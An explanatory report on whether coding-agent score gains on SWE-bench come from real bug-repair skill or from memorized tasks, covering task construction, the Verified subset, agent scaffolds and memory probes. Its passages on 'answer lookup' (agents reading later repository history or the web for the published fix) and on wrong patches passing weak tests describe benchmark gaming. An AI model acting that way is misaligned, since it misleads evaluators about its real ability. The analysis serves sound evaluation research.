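# Whether coding-agent gains on SWE-bench reflect problem solving or pattern matching

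## What SWE-bench measures and what could lie behind a pass

SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) for AI systems that repair software. Each problem comes from the public history of an open-source project, where somebody reported a fault and a developer fixed it. The AI system receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix, which is then checked using tests from the project. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023, and it became a standard test for coding agents, which are language models, such as Claude or GPT, that work through a software task by running commands and editing files.

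In 2023 the best system fixed about 2% of SWE-bench problems. By September 2026 the best one fixed 97% of a cleaned-up subset. The bugs, the fixes and the projects are public, and language models are trained on public code. A model may therefore pass a task because it can repair software, or because its training data included the project's code or even the fix itself.

### Building and grading a task

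Projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, collect bug reports and feature requests as *issues*. A developer who wants to change the code submits a *pull request*, a set of edits that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

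For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository (all the project's files) from just before the fix. Two lists of *hidden tests*, which the agent does not see, check its patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check the repair. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. Each task also has a *gold patch*, the human-written fix that the maintainers merged, which serves as the reference solution.

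A typical SWE-bench task is a small edit to a large codebase. Jimenez and colleagues report that, on average, an issue is 195 words long, a repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and a gold patch changes 33 lines.

To grade an attempt, the benchmark's software restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The attempt passes only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The share of tasks an agent passes is its *resolve rate*. The grader does not compare the agent's patch with the gold patch, so a quite different fix can pass. It also does not check how the agent arrived at its patch.

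### One task from report to grade

The task `django__django-11099` is among the simplest in SWE-bench. Django, a Python framework for building websites, has two short classes that check usernames, one for names in plain English letters and one for names in any script. Both classes used to compare the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the `$` marks the end, and the part between allows letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation marks.

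In Python, though, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a string, so the validator accepted usernames that ended in one. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse explained the problem, named the module and proposed a replacement, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\A` and `\Z` match only at the start and end of the string. The agent has only that report and the code to work from.

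The gold patch, from March 2019, changes one line in each class. The merged pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, differs slightly from the proposal. According to the discussion under Grosse's report, the developer went back from `\A` to `^` after confirming that the two behave the same here, because Django does not turn on the multi-line mode in which they would differ. The developer also extended the tests. In Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, from a later Django release, each list of names to reject includes one that ends in a line break, and the validators must still accept names such as "joe" and "René".

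The task's record on Hugging Face, which hosts the data set, lists three fail-to-pass tests. Two are the username tests, and the third concerns the help text of a password check, which has nothing to do with line breaks. Jimenez and colleagues compiled these lists automatically by comparing the test logs from before and after the fix, so the third test presumably went from failing to passing because of some incidental difference between the two runs. Such oddities are one reason people later reviewed the tasks by hand.

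*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) summarizes two agents' runs on this task. Both agents found the file and used the pattern from the report, with `\A`, rather than the merged one. One agent wrote test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django's settings, then wrote a script that tested only the patterns, and submitted without running Django's tests. The other ran all 494 tests in the authentication suite before finishing. The two patterns accept exactly the same names, so no username test could distinguish these patches from the gold patch, and the grade would not reflect how carefully each agent had tested its work.

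### The Verified subset

Many of the original tasks were less fair than this one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a complaint that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion that the agent never sees, so an agent could fix the fault sensibly and still fail.

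Most of the SWE-bench scores that companies quote come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly drawn tasks. Three developers independently scored each task from 0 to 3 on two questions: whether the issue specified the task clearly enough, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three scores for each question and removed any task that got a 2 or 3 on either. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other defects, 68.3% of the tasks were removed. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that needed more than an hour's work and drew the rest at random.

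The review strictly screened out tasks that might unfairly fail an agent, but it only partly screened for tasks that a model could pass for the wrong reason. Reviewers could report other major defects, such as tests that were easy to game, in a free-text field, and tasks flagged there were also removed. But none of the review's questions dealt with memorization, and OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

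A score on SWE-bench Verified largely reflects small fixes to Django, a project that any model trained on public code has probably seen many times. Django supplies 850 of the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 37%, and Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that it makes up nearly half of Verified. The five largest projects make up over 80% of Verified, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%.

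### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In the first results, from 2023, Claude 2 led by resolving 1.96% of the full set. It could not run anything. A search routine chose some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single attempt. By August 2024 the leading agents resolved 20% of the full set. On Verified, the dated leaderboard entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* rise from 22.4% for a GPT-4 agent of April 2024 to 53.0% that October, 73.2% in May 2025 and 79.2% in December 2025. Companies reported slightly higher figures, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months. Scores then began rising faster again. On Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, which runs nearly every model with the same minimal set of tools, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0%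 on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 96.2%. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has 76.4% there. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated.

These figures are not directly comparable. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, mostly because Verified excludes the impossible tasks. Results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software around a language model that gives it tools, a working loop and instructions. The rise of about 20 points on Vals AI's leaderboard is unusual because both models ran in the same scaffold, so a difference in scaffold can't explain it.

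A 97% score on SWE-bench Verified is puzzling because it leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, yet OpenAI's reviewers found about 82 tasks whose tests or descriptions made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. That finding was part of the reason OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. Either the reviewers were too severe, or the newest models get the missing details from somewhere other than the issue.

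### Four sources of a pass

*Repair skill* is the ability to find and fix a bug from the code and the report, even in code the model has never seen. On the username task, a model using this skill would search for the class names in the report, open the file, understand what `$` does in Python and change both patterns, none of which requires prior knowledge of Django.

*Repository familiarity* is knowledge, gained in training, of a project's file layout, names and conventions, without memory of the particular fix. A model familiar with Django can go straight to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` and start the test suite without looking up how. Human maintainers have the same advantage, and it does help with work on Django. It helps much less with a company's private code, which is why Brand and Denain doubt that Verified scores carry over to the closed code most engineers work on.

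*Instance recall* is a model's memory of a particular benchmark task or its fix from training. It requires *contamination*, meaning that benchmark tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data, which is hard to avoid for tasks like these. For example, Django's documentation site shows the corrected username patterns. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 94% of the issues were older than the training cutoffs of the models it examined, and later models have later cutoffs.

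The username task shows what recall looks like. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier and asked for the fix, the model produced the merged pattern, with `^`. A reader of the report would more likely have copied `\A`, as the two agents did. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, a September 2026 study that relies on the same principle, human experts reveal an issue to a model piece by piece and look for task-specific details in its answers that the prompt has not yet supplied.

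In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing results on tasks with fixes from before that year and tasks with newer fixes. Claude 2, given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and they took the small gap as a sign that it wasn't relying on memory. That was a fair reading then, but a model that fails 95% of the time can hardly be relying much on remembered fixes, so we can infer little from the result about models that pass nearly everything.

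*Answer lookup* is finding the published fix while the task is running. An agent can find it in the repository if its copy still contains the project's later history, or online if it has web access. This doesn't require contamination, so even a model that had never seen Django's code could do it. To prevent this, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, another independent run of the benchmark, cuts off network access and deletes all history later than the issue.

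Several of these can contribute to the same pass, and any one of them might have been enough alone, which makes evidence of recall hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash has evidently seen the username fix before, but the issue report spells out a working fix, so a capable model with no memory of the task would pass too. Its memory proves that it was exposed to the task, but showing that the exposure raised its score would require removing the memory and checking whether the model still passes.

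Some passes require little of any of the four. Aleithan and colleagues read 251 passing patches by an agent built on GPT-4 and found that in 32.67% of cases, the issue or the comments under it already outlined the solution. They call this cheating. Brand and Denain disagree, since real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. I think they are right that such a pass isn't cheating, but it is weak evidence that an agent can diagnose faults. The percentage may also be too high, because it counts hints in the comments, whereas Jimenez and colleagues kept earlier comments in a separate field that their own experiments did not use.

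Another 31.08% of those patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed because the tests were too weak to catch them. On SWE-bench Verified, the same was true of 25 of 112 passing patches. The agent is two years old and newer ones may produce fewer such patches, but passing the tests still doesn't guarantee that a patch fixes the issue.

### Two meanings of pattern matching

The term "pattern matching", which sceptics often contrast with problem solving, covers two different things, one of which is usually called expertise. An experienced engineer who sees `$` at the end of a Python validation pattern immediately thinks of the trailing line break it lets through, because this is a known mistake. When a program crashes on an empty list, the same engineer looks for a missing check. Both responses rely on patterns learnt from earlier code. If a model has learnt thousands of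 such patterns and applies the right one in a project it has never seen, it has solved the problem in any sense that matters to the person who reported it.

Other patterns hold in only one repository. Examples include which file contains Django's username checks and what its developers named a new option in a certain release. The extreme case is a patch memorized line by line. Such knowledge raises the score on a benchmark in which Django makes up nearly half the tasks, but it doesn't help with other codebases.

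So the useful distinction is between what carries over to unfamiliar code and what does not, whatever one thinks goes on inside the model. Experiments can test this distinction, although it is not perfectly sharp, because Python projects share many conventions and a habit learnt from Django may help with another web framework.

### A working test

A gain on SWE-bench reflects repair skill to the extent that it persists when the task is new, the names are changed, the agent cannot access the published fix, and the grader accepts any correct fix.

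Each condition removes a particular advantage. A *fresh task* is one whose issue and fix postdate the model's training data, so the model has no fix to remember. Renaming files, classes and functions makes much of what the model knows about the repository unusable and removes the cues that might help it recall an old fix. Without the repository's later history or access to the web, the agent can't look up the answer. If the grader accepts every correct fix, the agent gains no advantage from knowing details found only in the original developer's version. The grader must still reject wrong fixes, or agents could pass with them, as they can when tests are weak.

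The test concerns gains, and a gain is a difference between two models. Take an older and a newer model, and measure both under the ordinary conditions and under the four stricter ones. The surviving share is then

(newer − older, strict conditions) ÷ (newer − older, ordinary conditions).

Suppose an older and a newer model have ordinary scores of 40% and 80% and strict scores of 30% and 60%. The gain shrinks from 40 points to 30, so three quarters of it remains. If the strict scores were 35% and 45%, only a quarter would remain. If memorization raises both models' scores by ten points, the gain stays the same. Contamination can therefore explain a rise from 76% to 97% only if it helped the newer model more than the older one, which is a stronger claim than that the newer model has seen the tasks.

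The strict conditions create their own problems in practice. New tasks can be harder or easier than the old ones for reasons unrelated to memory, so both models have to attempt the same new tasks, and those should match the old ones in difficulty. Good names help any reader, even one who has never seen the project, so a drop after renaming can overstate how much a model relied on familiarity. Each condition also does little on its own. A new Django issue still involves familiar files in familiar places, and an old bug with new names may still be recognisable from the structure of the code.

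## How agent scaffolds work and how much of the gain is theirs

The first SWE-bench results, from 2023, came from models that wrote each patch in a single attempt. Within a year, researchers had put models into scaffolds that let them search the repository, run code and revise their edits, and scores rose several-fold. A scaffold does not change a model's weights, so it adds nothing to what the model has memorized. But it can help the model use what it has memorized, so gains from scaffolds may still partly reflect contamination.

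### SWE-agent's loop

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed that language models use an ordinary Linux command line badly. A text search can return too many irrelevant lines, and the standard commands for changing part of a file don't show whether the edit worked. The team instead built a small set of commands for the model, called an agent-computer interface.

SWE-agent works in turns. In each turn the model writes a short note about what it intends and a single command. The software runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns the output. On the username task described earlier, a run could go like this:

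1. *Search.* The command `search_dir UsernameValidator` lists the files that contain the name, with the number of matches in each. If there are more than 50 results, SWE-agent withholds them and asks for a narrower search.
2. *Open.* The command `open django/contrib/auth/validators.py` shows up to 100 numbered lines, and the model can scroll or jump to a line.
3. *Edit.* The `edit` command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If the change would introduce a syntax error, such as bad indentation, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error, the attempted code and the original.
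4. *Run.* The model writes a small script that tries a username ending in a line break, runs it, and goes back to editing if the validator still accepts the name. Many runs begin with this script.
5. *Submit.* The `submit` command collects the edits into a patch.

To keep the model's input short, SWE-agent reduces all but the last five outputs to a single line each. In the experiments, an attempt ended once it had cost $4, and SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed.

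GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench set with SWE-agent, compared with 1.31% in the single-attempt set-up of 2023. Yang and colleagues changed parts of the interface one at a time to see which mattered, using the same model on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes.

| Configuration (GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench Lite) | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Standard SWE-agent | 18.0% |
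| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without one | 7.3% |

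Six runs of the standard version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of these drops are too large to be run-to-run noise, although removing the worked example lost only five tasks. Editing mattered most. Even with the syntax check, more than half of the attempts on the full set included at least one rejected edit. The model did worse with a bad search tool than with none, because it tended to page through every result until it ran out of budget or context.

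The plain-shell results help explain the early rise in scores. On Lite, GPT-4 Turbo went from 2.67% in the single-attempt set-up to 11.0% with a plain shell and a worked example, and then to 18.0% with SWE-agent. More than half of that 15-point rise came from letting the model explore the repository and run code, and the rest came from SWE-agent's specially designed commands.

### Code as actions in OpenDevin

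OpenHands began as OpenDevin, an open-source project inspired by the commercial coding agent Devin. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the main agent's actions as pieces of Python, shell commands or instructions to a web browser. The software runs each action in an isolated container and adds the result to a record that the model reads before it acts again. A single action can contain a loop, so an agent could use one action to print every line in Django's authentication code that ends a pattern with `$`, whereas SWE-agent's own commands would need several searches. OpenHands also includes some file-editing functions adapted from SWE-agent.

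The main evidence for this design comes from an earlier paper, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested 17 models on 82 problems, such as planning a trip, that typically required several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of them when it wrote its actions as Python, 53.7% when it wrote them as text commands and 52.4% when it wrote them in JSON, a format for structured data. It also needed about two fewer turns with Python. When a problem took only one tool call, the same model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%), which suggests that the benefit comes from combining steps. None of these problems involved repairing a repository, so the support for code actions on SWE-bench is indirect.

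On SWE-bench Lite, Wang, Li and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. GPT-4o mini resolved 7.0% of the tasks, GPT-4o 22.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.0%. With another scaffold, SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 23.0% of the same tasks. In this comparison, changing the model moved the score by up to 19 points, while changing the scaffold moved it by 3.

### Simpler scaffolds with the same models

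Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) doubted that a model needed to choose its own next action, and in *Agentless* they built a pipeline with a fixed sequence of steps. The pipeline first locates the fault. The model is given the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and picks the files that look suspicious. A second search compares the text of the issue with the code. The model then narrows the location down to particular lines, using first an outline of the classes and functions in the chosen files and then the code itself.

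For the repair, the model writes 40 candidate patches, and the pipeline chooses one without access to the hidden tests. It runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It also has the model write a script that reproduces the reported fault, and prefers patches that make the script report success. If several patches remain, it picks the most common one.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. With the same model, OpenHands resolved 22.0% at $1.72 per task, and Moatless, another open-source agent, resolved 24.7%. Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison but not the best commercial ones, as MentatBot reached 38.0%, also with GPT-4o. Because Agentless generated 40 candidate patches for each task, its lead does not show that a fixed sequence of steps is better than letting the model choose its own, though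 it does show that the elaborate agents of mid-2024 gained little from having that choice.

In 2025 the SWE-agent team simplified their design into mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model only a shell. The program sends the conversation to the model, runs the shell command in the reply, adds the output to the conversation, and repeats until the task is complete (*Notes on mini-swe-agent*, 2025). Its developers reported 65% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in a scaffold that it kept private. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent for a separate leaderboard that compares models in the same scaffold.

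In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with a plain shell reached 61% of its SWE-agent score. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4 in a similarly plain loop reached about 93% of its score in Anthropic's own scaffold. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, as do SWE-agent and Anthropic's scaffold, but the increase makes sense because by 2025 companies were training models specifically to work as coding agents. Some of what SWE-agent had supplied is now built into the model's weights, so it counts as the model's contribution in any comparison of scaffolds.

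Results from 2026 fit this picture. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks in several programming languages. On the repaired set, Kimi K3 resolved 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-6 Astra resolved 96.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The models differ as well as the scaffolds, so this does not measure what Codex adds, but a model can evidently score very high with a minimal loop. The paper also found, in a separate comparison using open-weight models, that changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

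### How far scores differ between scaffolds

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified shows a much wider spread. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified the model and scaffold behind each entry, as far as the records allowed, and compared entries that shared a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds, a spread of 29.8 points. The spread was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 across eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o across six. By comparison, the top thirty entries are within 8.8 points of each other.

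Not all of that spread is due to design. Five pairings of model and scaffold appear more than once, and the scores within each pairing differ by 2.6 to 23.2 points. The largest gap is for an agent from the software company EPAM, which scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates, presumably because EPAM kept improving it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, adds that published results often differ in model version, reasoning settings and number of retries.

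Such settings can matter as much as the scaffold itself. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports tests of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for use in SWE-agent, inside a copy of Django. The model scored 39.62 with a limit of ten steps, 63.51 with a limit of 75, and 66.57 without any scaffold. Most of the 27-point gap between the first and last scores came from the step limit, but anyone who had tested SWE-agent only with ten steps would have attributed the whole gap to the scaffold.

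Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to separate the contributions statistically, using 166 public runs on Verified. The analysis treats the log-odds that a run solves a task as

model + scaffold + pairing − task difficulty,

where the pairing term covers whatever is peculiar to one model in one scaffold, including noise. Across all runs, models account for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairings for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and for those the data cannot tell the two apart. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. There the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, though with so few runs the scaffold's share could lie anywhere between 2% and 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which far more models have run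 in several scaffolds, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

Liu and colleagues give scaffolds more weight. In their fit, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 37.6 points and the best and worst models by 47.9. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a range, which depends only on the two most extreme scaffolds, with a variance, which depends on all of them. Neither study is an experiment. Teams choose a model and tune their scaffold to it, so a strong team can improve both at once. The variance among entries also doesn't measure how much scaffolds contributed to the rise in scores over time, which requires comparing an earlier system with a later one.

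The leading entries solve largely the same tasks, whatever their design. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) covers 178 entries on the Lite and Verified leaderboards, most of them from industry, and describes widely varying architectures. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten entries on Verified all solve 285 tasks in common and all fail another 51. Of two leading systems, the stronger typically solves 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solves, compared with 77.4% expected by chance. Difficulty explains at least some of this overlap, because human reviewers had rated the shared successes as quicker to fix than the shared failures. Memory of the same public fixes would also produce overlap, so the overlap does not favour either explanation.

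### Taking one gain apart

To separate the model's share of a gain from the scaffold's, researchers have to run both models in both scaffolds. Yang and colleagues did this on the full set of 2,294 tasks. They ran GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and the newer Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) in the single-attempt retrieval set-up of 2023 and in the newer scaffold, SWE-agent.

| | GPT-4 Turbo (older) | Claude 3 Opus (newer) |
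|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, single attempt (old) | 1.31% | 3.79% |
| SWE-agent (new) | 12.47% | 10.46% |

From the old pair to the new pair, the resolve rate rises from 1.31% to 10.46%, a gain of 9.15 points. It has three parts:

- Changing only the model adds 3.79 − 1.31 = 2.48 points.
- Changing only the scaffold adds 12.47 − 1.31 = 11.16 points.
- The interaction, which is what remains after adding those two, is 9.15 − 2.48 − 11.16 = −4.49 points.

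The interaction is negative because the newer model gained less from SWE-agent than the older one did. The split of the gain between model and scaffold therefore depends on which changes first. If the model changes first, it accounts for 2.48 points and the scaffold for 6.67. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for 11.16 points and the model change lowers the score by 2.01. Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold 8.92 points and the model 0.24, so the scaffold produced most of this particular gain under all three calculations.

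The budget limit is at least one cause of the interaction. Claude 3 Opus cost more to run, and the $4 limit cut off slightly more than half of its attempts, compared with about 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's. A different limit might have produced a different split. Yang and colleagues had also designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo.

An interaction can even be larger than the whole gain. On Verified, according to Bulut, GPT-4o resolved 38% or 39% of tasks in Agentless but only 26% in EPAM's agent, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 53%. The interaction that Liu and colleagues calculated implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 50% in Agentless. Switching from GPT-4o in Agentless to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EPAM's agent therefore gains about 14 points. Changing only the model adds about 12 points, changing only the scaffold subtracts about 13, and the interaction adds about 15. EPAM's agent may have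 suited one model and not the other, or the two models may have run in different versions of it. EPAM's first entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 39.6%, which was also well below that model's score in Agentless. If GPT-4o ran only in an early version, much of the apparent interaction is the difference between an early and a late version of the same scaffold.

Scaffolds explain much of the rise out of single figures in 2024, but little of the recent rise towards 100%. The gain in the table comes from a short period when models went from having no tools to having some. EPAM's agent solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, so the newer model depended less on the choice between them. The recent 20-point rise on Vals AI's leaderboard took place within a single scaffold.

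### Why a scaffold gain is not proof of repair skill

A scaffold can raise a score by giving the model evidence it would otherwise lack. The issue seldom contains the faulty code, so a model that cannot open the file has to write a fix without seeing what it is changing. If the model can also run the code, it can test its diagnosis. Using such evidence well is a large part of the skill of fixing bugs.

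*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that GPT-5-nano, a small model, resolved up to 31% of 100 Verified tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent. It solved none when the researchers put the relevant files directly into its input, padded to 64,000 tokens (mostly short words or parts of words), and asked for a patch in one attempt. A model that simply remembered the fixes should not have needed to explore, so the difference is evidence against memorization. However, many of the single attempts failed because the model named the wrong file or wrote a patch with a malformed header. This weakens the evidence, because a remembered fix would have failed in the same way.

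More generally, a model that remembers a fix still has to turn that memory into a working patch, and scaffolds make this easier. Suppose a model vaguely recalls that the username fix was in `validators.py` and replaced `$` with `\Z`. In the single-attempt set-up, it must also reproduce the surrounding lines accurately enough for the patch to apply. In SWE-agent, it can open the file, see the line and replace it by number. The scaffold raises the score even though the model is still relying on its memory of the fix.

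Search tools similarly make a model's familiarity with a repository more useful. In Agentless, GPT-4o shortlisted files after seeing only the issue and the tree of file names, and for 78.67% of the Lite tasks its shortlist included the files that the gold patch changed. Good file names help a newcomer too, so this doesn't prove that the model remembered the repository, but a model that has read Django's code many times in training will get more out of such a list than one that has not. A fixed pipeline or a search command turns that advantage into a higher score on Django tasks.

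Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to recall a fix it has seen. If the model reproduces a remembered fix in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 40 attempts contains it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The same arithmetic applies to a fix that the model works out for itself, so a gain from sampling doesn't show whether the successful patch was remembered or worked out. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 17.9% of SWE-bench Lite in an average run, but 32.7% in at least one of six runs.

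The extra attempts help only if the scaffold selects the correct patch. Agentless ends with a majority vote, which works against a rare correct patch unless tests have eliminated the common wrong ones. Those tests are unreliable. GPT-4o wrote scripts that seemed to reproduce the fault for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those scripts passed after Xia and colleagues applied the gold patch. Better selection would raise scores whether the model remembered the correct patches or worked them out.

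Some tools, such as a shell or a browser, also open a route to answer lookup.

### What the steps of a run can reveal

An agent leaves a record of its commands, so researchers can use that record as well as the final grade to check different explanations of a pass. On the username task, an agent relying on repair skill should test a name that ends in a line break before it edits anything. If a later test fails, its next edit should respond to the failure. It should also spend more steps exploring when the code is unfamiliar.

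An agent that is familiar with a repository should find the right file in fewer steps, but it still has to diagnose the fault. Renaming the files removes this shortcut, and agents do explore more when names are changed.

With instance recall, the record contains no diagnosis. The agent edits early, perhaps before reproducing the issue, and runs tests only to confirm a patch that it then leaves unchanged. Answer lookup is the easiest to spot, because the agent has to run a command that reads later repository history or contacts a website.

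The runs Yang and colleagues recorded show some of each pattern except the last, which their counts don't cover. In 156 of the 286 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved on the full set, the model began by creating a script, filling it in and running it, as someone who did not yet know the answer might. But SWE-agent's prompt includes a worked example and advice on strategy, so the model may have been following instructions. In ten solved tasks, the model searched, opened a file and edited it within its first three commands. This could mean that the model recalled the fix or that the issue spelled it out.

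The next step is harder to interpret. After running its script, the model searched for a file by name in 71 cases, searched the code for a word in 26, and opened a file without searching in 15. The file names it searched for could have come from the issue, the error message its script had just produced, or memory, and the command counts don't distinguish between these sources. Run length doesn't either. Solved tasks took a median of 12 steps and unsolved ones an average of 21, which we would expect if the solved tasks were easier, but also if the model already knew some of the answers.

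The content of the edit is better evidence than the order of the commands. If the edit uses an option name or error message that matches the gold patch but appears neither in the issue nor in any earlier output, the agent got it from somewhere else. A common convention could explain an obvious name, but probably not an arbitrary one.

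## Testing whether models remember the tasks

Researchers can also test a model's memory without asking it to repair anything, by withholding the code a repair would need and checking whether the model can supply it. Such tests have found signs that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek remember parts of SWE-bench, but it is much harder to establish how many passes depend on that memory.

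### Three probes for memory

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on problems that should be hard for anyone who had not seen the code before. The models range from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to o3 and Claude Opus 4, from 2025.

In the file test, the model is given the project's name and the text of the issue, but no code or list of files, and has to name a file that needs changing. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the path of a file in the gold patch. Some issues mention the file, so the researchers also report results for only the issues in which a simple search found no file path or import statement. On SWE-bench Verified, that leaves 365 of the 500 tasks.

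In the function test, the model sees the issue and the faulty file, but with every function that the gold patch changes cut out, and has to write those functions again. The score depends on 5-grams, which are runs of five consecutive tokens:

overlap = (5-grams in the model's code that also occur in the fixed code) ÷ (all 5-grams in the model's code) × 100.

If the model repeats a 5-gram, the repeats count only up to the number of times that 5-gram occurs in the fixed code. Suppose the fixed code contains `if username is None or password is None` and the model writes `if username is None or not password`. If each word is a token, the model's line has three 5-grams, and only `if username is None or` occurs in the fixed code. The overlap is 33%, even though the two conditions do nearly the same thing, because the measure compares only the wording of the code.

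The completion test withholds the issue and gives the model only the lines just before a passage that the gold patch changed. The model continues from there. A task counts as a match if the model reproduces at least one changed passage exactly.

On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks, the most of the ten models. In the function test, Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, at 34.9%, but no model exceeded 18.2% on any set of tasks from outside the original benchmark. In the completion test, exact matches ranged from 11.7% of tasks for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.

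### Old issues against new ones

A high score on these tests means little without a baseline, because a good programmer can guess some file names and code. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the file and function tests on five other sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Correct file, range of ten models | Average | Average for issues with no path or import | Function overlap, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
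| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67% | 59% | 34.9% |
| Full SWE-bench, outside Verified | 200 | 57–71% | 64% | 57% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 50% | 39% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56% | 50% | 37% | 13.9% |
| Refactoring tasks in Python | 39 | 17–51% | 34% | 33% | 18.1% |
| C# projects | 75 | 20–36% | 25% | 12% | 16.4% |

The file results in this table come from the paper's bar charts, because the text gives different figures for two of the sets. According to the text, models named a correct file for 50–68% of the newer issues and less than 53% of the issues from other projects. The charts show 43–59% and 46–56%, respectively.

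The text's figures for the newer issues cannot be right. Of the 217 newer issues, 160 contain no path or import, and no model got more than half of these (80) right. Even a model that got all the other 57 right would reach only 137, or 63%. The text's figures may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

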